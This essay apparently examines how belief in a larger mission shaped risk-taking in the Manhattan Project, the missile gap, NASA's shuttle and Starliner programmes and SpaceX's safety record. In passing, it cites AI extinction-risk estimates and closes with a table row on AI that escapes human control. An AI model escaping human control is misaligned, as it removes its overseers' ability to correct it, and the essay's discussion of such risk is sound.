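Teller worried about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they carry positive charges, but in a very hot gas they can collide hard enough to fuse. Two can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two atoms. The helium nucleus flies off and heats the surrounding gas. If that heat caused enough further fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

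But hot gas also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and most of those X-rays escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the gas faster than radiation cools it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these rates in LA-602, a secret report of August 1946. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

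*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on LessWrong, goes through the calculation. Where the three physicists were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that every nitrogen collision with enough energy would cause fusion, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, the safety factor never fell below 1.6.

That figure is close to 1, but it applied only at a temperature of about 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about one million degrees. The extreme heat would also have had to fill a sphere 57 meters in radius, because helium nuclei would have escaped a smaller one before passing on their energy. According to the LessWrong post, the first bomb fell short of heating such a sphere by a factor of about a hundred million.

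Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished LA-602 thirteen months after the first test, so it can't show how confident anyone was beforehand. Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's wartime calculations came before the test, and Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain. Teller sounded less sure in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. The three physicists ended LA-602 by calling for further work, partly because they lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

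*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In experiments in the 1950s, they fused less readily than assumed in LA-602. Wiescher says in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that the early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though the models turned out to be pretty good.

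The margin was so wide that a moderate error in the numbers would not have mattered, but an overlooked process might have. The physicists did overlook the process by which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled carbon-14's share of atmospheric carbon.

### Three in a million

The most famous number in this story, a limit of about three in a million on the acceptable chance of vaporizing the Earth, is probably not real. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts Buck's claim that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe answered in the 1970s, "Ignition is not a matter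 of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Philip Ball, in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir.

The figure of three in a million is also doubtful because comparing energy gain with energy loss produces a ratio, not a probability. To get a probability, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the whole analysis was wrong, and nobody has produced such an estimate from the time.

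A limit of three in a million on the risk of killing everyone would have allowed about 7,000 deaths in expectation, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's example also count, the figure is 30 billion. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton thought extinction was worse than a German victory. Someone who thought the two were equally bad would accept any risk of extinction that was smaller than the resulting drop in the chance of a German victory.

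Oppenheimer and Compton decided to carry on while others did the calculations. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, later found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the question. Hitler did hear a version of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of the Earth becoming a glowing star.

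Wartime secrecy ruled out asking the public, but the scientists could have told the president or asked physicists outside the project to check their work. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist, raised a similar concern before the Navy's 1946 bomb tests, writing to Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

People still use the story to warn about recklessness. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited it in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition about slowing AI development, as an example of people running a test they thought might ignite the atmosphere. The LessWrong post correctly objects that the physicists had ruled this out before the test, but the correction makes AI look worse by comparison, because AI developers have no calculation like Bethe's. Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance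 that AI destroys humanity, 10%, is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, although Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, not a single test.

### Fallout over New Mexico

The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. In the weeks before, Los Alamos physicists had warned that radioactive dust might fall on people downwind. The Army sent out radiation monitors and kept soldiers and trucks ready for an evacuation, but did not warn the residents, some of whom lived within about 20 miles. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had prepared a cover story about an exploding ammunition dump. He wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, and the test went ahead after a night of thunderstorms.

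The Army evacuated nobody, and families in the area went on drinking rainwater from their cisterns and milk from their own animals. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that monitors had measured exposure rates in public areas 10,000 times higher than current rules allow.

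Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined historical weather data with a model of how particles drift and settle. They found that the cloud first moved northeast and that fallout reached 46 states within ten days. This fits earlier evidence of radioactive contamination in cardboard that factories in Indiana and Iowa made in 1945 for packing X-ray film. Their maps do not show how many people the fallout harmed.

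In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute studied the harm from the Trinity test to the roughly 580,000 people who lived in New Mexico at the time of the test. They estimated that residents received more than 90% of their lifetime radiation dose from Trinity in the first year, and projected the extra cancers through 2034.

| Type of cancer | Extra cases (90% uncertainty range) |
|---|---|
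| Solid cancers, except thyroid and most skin cancers | 210 to 460 |
| Thyroid cancer | 80 to 530 |
| Leukemia, except one chronic form | Up to 10 |

New Mexico residents would have had about 183,000 solid cancers in that period without the test, so doctors can't tell which patients Trinity made ill. The effect is clearer in the five counties with the most fallout, where the test may have caused 17% to 58% of thyroid cancers.

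The war explains why the Army kept quiet on July 16, but not why officials still didn't tell families to stop drinking the water after August 6, when the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the weapon to the world. The area also got little scientific attention. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* describes a bibliography of 447 technical reports related to fallout, of which only 17 mentioned New Mexico in the title or location. In 1990, Congress passed a law to compensate people exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, but did not include the people downwind of Trinity until 2025.

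### Patients and physicists

Doctors on the project wanted to know how much plutonium a worker could safely absorb. They could measure plutonium in urine, but they didn't know what fraction of a dose the body excretes. To find out, doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker recovering from a car crash near the project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that, with one exception, the patients had probably not known they were part of an experiment that would not help them.

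The experiment had a decent purpose, protecting workers, and in April 1945 the doctors could argue that the war left no time for a slower method. But they injected only three of the 18 subjects before Japan surrendered. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". By then the commission was using secrecy to protect itself from the American public. The commission both promoted nuclear technology and regulated its safety until Congress separated those jobs in the 1970s.

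Two physicists also died at Los Alamos after the fighting stopped. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules. He was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the pile and received a fatal dose of radiation.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium, using a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later. He had done the demonstration successfully many times, which had probably made it seem safer than it was. Los Alamos switched to remote-controlled equipment only after his death.

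Slotin and Daghlian understood the danger better than almost anyone and mostly risked their own lives, though seven other people were in the room with Slotin. The patients and the ranchers did not choose their risks. No wartime deadline required Slotin to use a screwdriver in May 1946, and Germany's defeat had removed the project's original justification more than a year earlier.

### Was Germany racing?

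Germany gave up on a full-scale bomb program in June 1942. Belfield explains that Speer and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that the army needed the labor and raw materials elsewhere. Belfield also cites Heisenberg's failure to rule out a runaway reaction. Ball rejects that explanation, and Speer's anecdote shows only that the idea bothered Hitler. The German physicists continued small reactor experiments. Ord thinks they probably never considered a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would have worked.

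That same month, Roosevelt approved building full-scale plants to make bomb material. The Americans did not know that Germany had just dropped out of the race, and they did not set up Alsos, an intelligence mission to look for evidence of German nuclear work, until late 1943. Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe and reached Strasbourg in November 1944. There it found the papers of Weizsäcker, the physicist whose government ties had alarmed Szilard and Einstein, which showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The following April, Alsos captured Germany's last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

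The race was real for a while, though never close. Germany had a head start in 1939, and Ord counts five major powers that worked on the bomb during the war. But Japan's project had only about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had only about 20 scientists when it resumed serious work in 1943. After mid-1942, the United States was the only country working at full speed. Soviet spies then copied much of its work, which helped Stalin get a bomb by 1949. The project may therefore have hastened the nuclear rivalry that its scientists later feared.

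### Why most of them stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 because he had learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. Ellsberg calls him the only scientist who resigned for that reason.

Some of the others may not have seen the intelligence reports, but everyone could see that Germany was losing, and everyone knew when it surrendered in May 1945. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. They most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

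The mission also changed once its first purpose had gone. At a meeting at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer argued that the world should know about the bomb before it designed the United Nations, or the new organization would be planning for peace without knowing about the greatest threat to it. That may have been a good argument, but most of the physicists had joined for a different reason. A project whose purpose can change from beating Hitler to saving soldiers to securing world peace has no obvious stopping point. Escalation of commitment probably also helped keep people on the project. Robert Wilson, who organized the meeting, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany fell.

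Some scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck recommended against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place and predicted that secrecy could not prevent an arms race. According to CERN Courier, the government classified the report top secret, and leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, gave the opposite advice. Their panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

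Szilard tried again in July with a petition to Truman, which 70 scientists signed. It asked Truman to decide himself whether to use the bomb, and to use it only if Japan knew the surrender terms and still refused to surrender. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from Truman. The surviving records suggest it was Groves, who held the petition until August 1 and then sent it to the War Department, where an official filed it.

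Even if Truman had read both documents, they probably would not have prevented the attacks. The dissenters also did not speak for everyone. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, 46% wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" before full use of the weapon, and 15% wanted the military to use it in whatever way was most effective. Neither document proposed abandoning the bomb. The bomb was nearly finished by the time scientists organized, and they had to send their objections through the people they were objecting to.

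### The missile gap

Belfield compares the bomb project with a later American scare. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite, and a government panel warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He recalls official estimates that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. With that many, the Soviets could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

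Ellsberg recalls believing that he and his colleagues at RAND were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". He worked 70-hour weeks, and he and another young colleague did not join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

According to Ellsberg, a secret 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 launchers, so Ellsberg's figure may be too low, but both numbers are far below several hundred. The Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to. For Ellsberg, this undermined the reason for the work he had been doing, which was the belief that the Soviets were preparing to conquer the world.

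Belfield concludes that the two American efforts brought nuclear bombs forward by perhaps a decade and long-range missiles by about five years. He warns that people who fear unsafe AI could make the same mistake about a rival country. He advises them to check whether they are really in a race, be wary of secrecy and use their power to refuse.

One reader objected that Belfield had built his argument on two examples that fit it. Governments have also underestimated rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four. Belfield replied that he meant to give a cautionary tale, not to show which error is more common. He also mentions the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 they had about 30 of the model in question. These cases show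 that intelligent people with access to secrets can be badly wrong about a race, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a given race is to be imaginary.

Belfield's estimates of the delay are also guesses. He speculates that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have agreed to control it. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests instead that it would have come only several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. That could have been more dangerous than a brief American monopoly.

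Another reader thought Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. In 1939 they knew that Germany had discovered fission and had some of the world's best physicists. Even a modest chance of Hitler getting the only atomic bomb was a strong reason to build one first, and Belfield agrees that they were "arguably right" given what they knew. In the earlier assurance game, a side that feared losing as much as a disaster should hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival building was below 20%. Few physicists in 1942 could have been that confident that Germany wasn't building a bomb, but anyone who had read Weizsäcker's papers in late 1944 should have been.

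The scientists' fear can therefore justify starting the project without justifying everything that followed. Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed the decision, but only if somebody had been willing to act on it. The Americans continued the project after Germany surrendered and tested their bomb ten weeks later. They also did not slow their missile program after learning that the missile gap with the Soviet Union was imaginary, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

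## How has belief in a larger purpose shaped risk-taking in spaceflight?

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy gave NASA its most famous deadline when he asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. NASA's purpose was national prestige and exploration, and nobody claimed that a Moon landing would save the species. NASA's accidents are therefore a useful comparison for SpaceX, because they involved deadlines and a sense of national purpose without that claim.

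On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown for the mission now known as Apollo 1 when a fire broke out in their sealed capsule, killing all three. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, as it had done in earlier spacecraft without starting a fire. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

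Engineers then redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the air in the cabin on the launch pad. NASA did not fly another crew for almost 21 months. It still met its deadline, reaching the Moon in July 1969, although nobody could have been sure in 1967 that the safety work would leave enough time.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They found more damage after later flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated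 it as an acceptable risk.

Some of Thiokol's engineers did not accept it. In a July 1985 memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly asked for a team to work on the joint and warned that the company was otherwise "in jeopardy of losing a flight". The same month, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved. A Marshall manager then waived the bar for six flights in a row.

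On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They feared that cold rubber would be slow to seal the joint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for a reassessment. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and the general manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

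McDonald also testified that the data on temperature had not been "totally conclusive". The engineers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be less than 0.5%. Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody set them out this way before the launch.

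The officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that the commission blamed managers there and at Thiokol for not telling senior shuttle officials about the danger. The crew had not heard about it either, so their willingness to fly was not consent to this particular risk.

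The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is somewhat higher than the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers'.

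Feynman also objected to how NASA reasoned about the damaged rings. On one flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But a safety factor is extra strength in a part that works as designed, and these rings were not supposed to erode at all.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the O-ring decisions and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find them knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule. She called what had gone wrong the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did not end in disaster.

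NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster joints in small steps. Engineers found unexpected damage, analyzed it and concluded that the joint had enough margin to fly again. That conclusion became the standard for judging the next flight. If the new damage was no worse, it counted as expected. If it was worse, the engineers did another analysis and widened the limit. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, but few people in 1981 would have agreed to everything NASA had accepted by 1985.

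*Feynman's Challenger appendix*, a blog post, gives a simpler account than Vaughan's, in which engineers recognized the danger and managers dismissed the evidence and the engineers' expertise. That fits the night before the launch, but many engineers had also signed off on flying with the flaw over the previous four years. Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for a mission-driven organization because it does not require anyone to be dishonest or especially reckless.

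NASA had planned to reach 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990 but managed only nine in 1985. Grounding the fleet to redesign a joint would have put that goal further out of reach, so everyone had a reason to accept the next analysis that supported flying.

### Columbia

NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the hole as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart with seven astronauts aboard.

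NASA specified that nothing should hit the shuttle in flight. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttle had always survived, managers came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights.

The board also found that NASA was under pressure to meet a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which would complete the American core of the station, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that day. Foam had struck a booster in October 2002, and NASA kept flying while it investigated the cause. The deadline can't explain why NASA had tolerated falling foam since 1981, but it gave NASA another reason not to delay flights to fix the problem.

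While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing that might have proved the shuttle was unsafe, but managers turned down or dropped their requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have demanded proof that it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A manager who wanted to fly with a known flaw would then need permission from someone who had nothing to gain from flying. NASA created such an authority but later spread its powers among engineers at its centers. In 2026, the agency's outside safety advisers were still asking for "assured independence from cost and schedule pressure",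 according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

### Starliner and Artemis

Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that a safety goal can become a reason to accept danger. NASA wanted two kinds of spacecraft that could take astronauts to the space station, so that it would not depend on SpaceX's Dragon alone. In June 2024, Starliner carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily could not fully control its movement before docking. NASA later sent the capsule home empty and brought the astronauts back on a Dragon in March 2025.

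Investigators of the Starliner flight found that NASA's wish for a second provider had sometimes overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Witnesses described a widespread belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. After the flight, NASA did not at first declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, even though the costs were a hundred times the threshold for its most serious mishap category. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators also criticized "overly risk-tolerant" leadership.

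A second spacecraft makes astronauts safer if it works, but NASA relied on that future benefit to justify flying people on Boeing's Starliner capsule before it was ready. The decision to return the capsule empty was better, though it was a major setback for Starliner's supporters. Marcia Smith reports in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026) that NASA and Boeing remain committed to the capsule.

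NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants the Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there. In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, called the plan for the first landing high risk. The panel objected to a "stacking of firsts", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*. The flight would have been the first to use SpaceX's lander, the lander's refueling in space and a new spacesuit, among other things.

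Isaacman then changed that flight, Artemis III, into a docking rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. The panel welcomed the change but still had doubts about Artemis IV, as Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. NASA requires SpaceX to land once without a crew and restart an engine, but not to show that the lander can take off and return to lunar orbit. A panel member said fueling the lander would take 22 launches, while Musk estimated six to eight. NASA has since said it will choose between SpaceX's lander and one from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin only after testing both, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

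Talk of a grand purpose doesn't by itself make people careless. Susan Helms, the former astronaut who chairs NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, praised the agency in a NASA statement for safely pursuing aims "to the great benefit of the future of humanity", though her panel has no launch date to meet.

### Injuries at SpaceX

SpaceX wants to settle Mars so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth. In November 2023, Reuters reporter Marisa Taylor documented at least 600 injuries to the company's workers since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters* reproduces her investigation.

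In 2014, SpaceX workers in McGregor, Texas, had no straps to hold down a load of foam insulation on a trailer, so one of them, Lonnie LeBlanc, sat on it. The wind blew him off, and he died of a head injury. SpaceX paid a $7,000 fine. In January 2022, a part flew off an engine during a pressure test in Hawthorne, California, and fractured the skull of Francisco Cabada, who was still in a coma almost two years later. Former employees said that engineers had already found a flaw in the part, and that managers had rejected a new training program because it would cause delays.

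Reuters calculated injury rates from the figures that SpaceX sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA.

| SpaceX site, 2022 | Injuries and illnesses per 100 workers | Multiple of the space-industry average (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| McGregor, Texas | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Hawthorne, California | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Redmond, Washington | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The industry average covers companies that make missiles and spacecraft, while workers at Brownsville also put up buildings and launch pads. But Brownsville was also well above that year's averages for construction (about 2.4) and for all private employers (about 3.0). McGregor and Hawthorne were below the average for all private employers.

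Brownsville's rate rose to 5.9 in 2023, Reuters reported the following year. TechCrunch later reported a rate of about 4.3 for 2024, still more than five times the space-industry average. ABC Color's *Fallas de seguridad en SpaceX* (2026) reported that safety failures contributed to the death of José Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old worker in Texas. *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure* (Ford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company was contesting a fine from Washington state, where workers had filed dozens of internal complaints about symptoms they blamed on chemicals from a neighboring lab.

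SpaceX did not answer Reuters's questions. It had told California's regulator that it trained its staff extensively and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure that injured Cabada. It added that safety was the job of the "responsible engineer" for each part. OSHA told Reuters that employers are responsible for safety, whomever they appoint. Two former executives said the company's leaders thought it unfair to hold SpaceX to the same standard as its competitors because SpaceX built and flew more than they did. Chris Cunnington, a former engineer, thought the company struck a good balance between speed and safety.

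Tom Moline, a former SpaceX engineer, told Reuters that the goal of reaching Mars quickly to save humanity "permeates every part of the company" and served to justify neglecting worker safety. SpaceX had fired Moline after he helped organize an open letter of complaint, so he had a grievance. But Reuters saw an email in which Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's chief operating officer, told Moline and others to focus on their jobs and on getting "humanity to Mars as quickly as possible". The letter was mainly about Musk's public behavior and the company's culture, not dangerous equipment, so the email is good evidence that a senior manager used the mission to dismiss criticism but weaker evidence that the mission made the factories dangerous.

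Differences between sites also suggest that belief in the mission does not fully explain SpaceX's injuries. Workers in Redmond served the same mission as those in Brownsville but had a sixth of the injury rate. The type of work, the pressure of Musk's deadlines and the inexperience of many Brownsville managers probably explain much of the gap. Fines did little to discourage shortcuts. Regulators had fined SpaceX a total of $50,836 for one death and seven serious incidents, at a time when investors valued the company at about $150 billion.

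### People under the flight path

SpaceX has also quarreled with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches to protect the public. In December 2020, the company launched a prototype of Starship, its largest rocket, after the FAA refused to waive a limit on public risk. The agency ordered an investigation but issued no fine. In 2024, it proposed fines of $633,009 over two launches in Florida. It said SpaceX had used a new control room and a new fuel site without approval and had skipped a required check before one launch. SpaceX complained that the FAA was slow to process its requests, and Musk threatened to sue.

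Some delays may have been unnecessary, but launching without FAA approval bypasses the only party in the dispute whose job is to represent people on the ground. The first flight of the complete Starship, in April 2023, destroyed much of its launch pad and scattered concrete over the surrounding land. The FAA then required 63 corrective actions.

The danger to airliners became clear on January 16, 2025, when a Starship exploded over the Caribbean. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) found in *We're Too Close to the Debris* that at least 21 planes appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone, and the airspace stayed closed for 86 minutes. After one SpaceX explosion, a plane with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption. Debris damaged no aircraft,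 and the agency did not suspend Starship's license even after another rocket exploded within three months.

Outsiders still can't fully check how close those planes came. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a SpaceX report on the accident for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, but the FAA had withheld information about where the debris fell. The report showed that SpaceX had used tourists' videos to help track the debris.

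SpaceX brings jobs and business to people who live near its launch site in Texas, but it also damages their homes. In an article by Yogev Israeli (2026) on the news site ynet, one resident asked, "But what about us who are here?" A Mars settlement that survived a catastrophe would not help these residents, even if SpaceX is right about its value to the species.

### Shares for a city on Mars

SpaceX has tied Musk's pay to its mission. In January 2026, the board granted him a billion shares that he can keep only if the company meets its targets, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). To keep all of them, Musk must raise SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, an arrangement Fortune (2026) compared to science fiction.

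The condition gives some support to the view that the mission is sincere, since a board interested only in profit could have tied the award to the share price alone. But it doesn't require the settlement to be able to survive without Earth, so Musk would still earn the shares if its million people depended on monthly deliveries of medicine.

Musk also controls most of the votes at SpaceX. The company told investors that its Class B shares carry ten votes each and that their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk held 85.1% of the voting power before the offering, according to Bloomberg. SpaceX said it would rely on stock-exchange exemptions for controlled companies, which can excuse them from having a majority of independent directors. Musk had complained of having too little say at Tesla, according to Semafor.

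A founder with that much control can keep spending on Mars when other shareholders would prefer dividends, and could also pay for safety measures they consider excessive. But directors who think a deadline is dangerous have little power against a founder who can remove them, so a mission meant to benefit everyone depends heavily on one man's judgment of how much risk to take.

### The case for moving fast

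SpaceX's defenders point out that nobody was aboard the Starships that exploded. The company builds prototypes quickly, flies them before they are perfect and uses the failures to improve the next ones. This can be cheaper and more informative than years of analysis, and a failure without a crew may prevent a later one with a crew. NASA's managers, by contrast, were reassured when flights succeeded despite damage.

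By the end of 2025, SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket more than 550 times. It lost two missions in flight, in 2015 and 2024, and another rocket exploded on the launch pad in 2016. Its failure rate is well under 1%, compared with about 1.5% for the shuttle. The US Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX in October 2026 while a competitor's rocket was grounded, according to a headline in SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). NASA's safety panel doubted that Starship would be ready for the Moon in time but found it hard to imagine another contractor matching SpaceX's pace.

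Astronauts on Falcon 9 also know that they are taking a serious risk. Technicians accept some danger as part of the job, but Cabada could not have agreed to stand near a part with a known flaw unless someone had told him about the flaw. Passengers flying over the Caribbean had not agreed to any risk. A rocket's reliability doesn't resolve either complaint, because Falcon 9 could have had the same record with better training in Hawthorne, and SpaceX could test Starship over emptier airspace if it accepted a less convenient route.

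### Would a settlement on Mars make humanity safer?

"We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," SpaceX wrote in its prospectus, as Fortune reported. The comparison gives only limited support for settling Mars, because Earth still had air, water and surviving mammals after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, while Mars has almost no oxygen, an average temperature of about −60°C and dangerous levels of radiation. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that even a badly damaged Earth would be a better place to live. For most disasters, shelters on Earth stocked with food would protect some survivors sooner than a Mars settlement could, and for far less money.

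Estimates of how many people a settlement would need to survive without supplies from Earth depend on what the settlers have to make for themselves. Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could have enough working hours to meet their basic needs if they shared work efficiently and kept their technology simple. Musk's figure of a million is more plausible for a society that has to make computer chips, medicines and replacement parts for the machines that supply its air.

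Many of the largest dangers might also reach Mars. The table uses estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who stresses that they are rough personal judgments.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe over the next century | Would a self-sufficient Mars settlement escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
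| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless someone attacked it |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Perhaps, since the months-long voyage would act as a quarantine |
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

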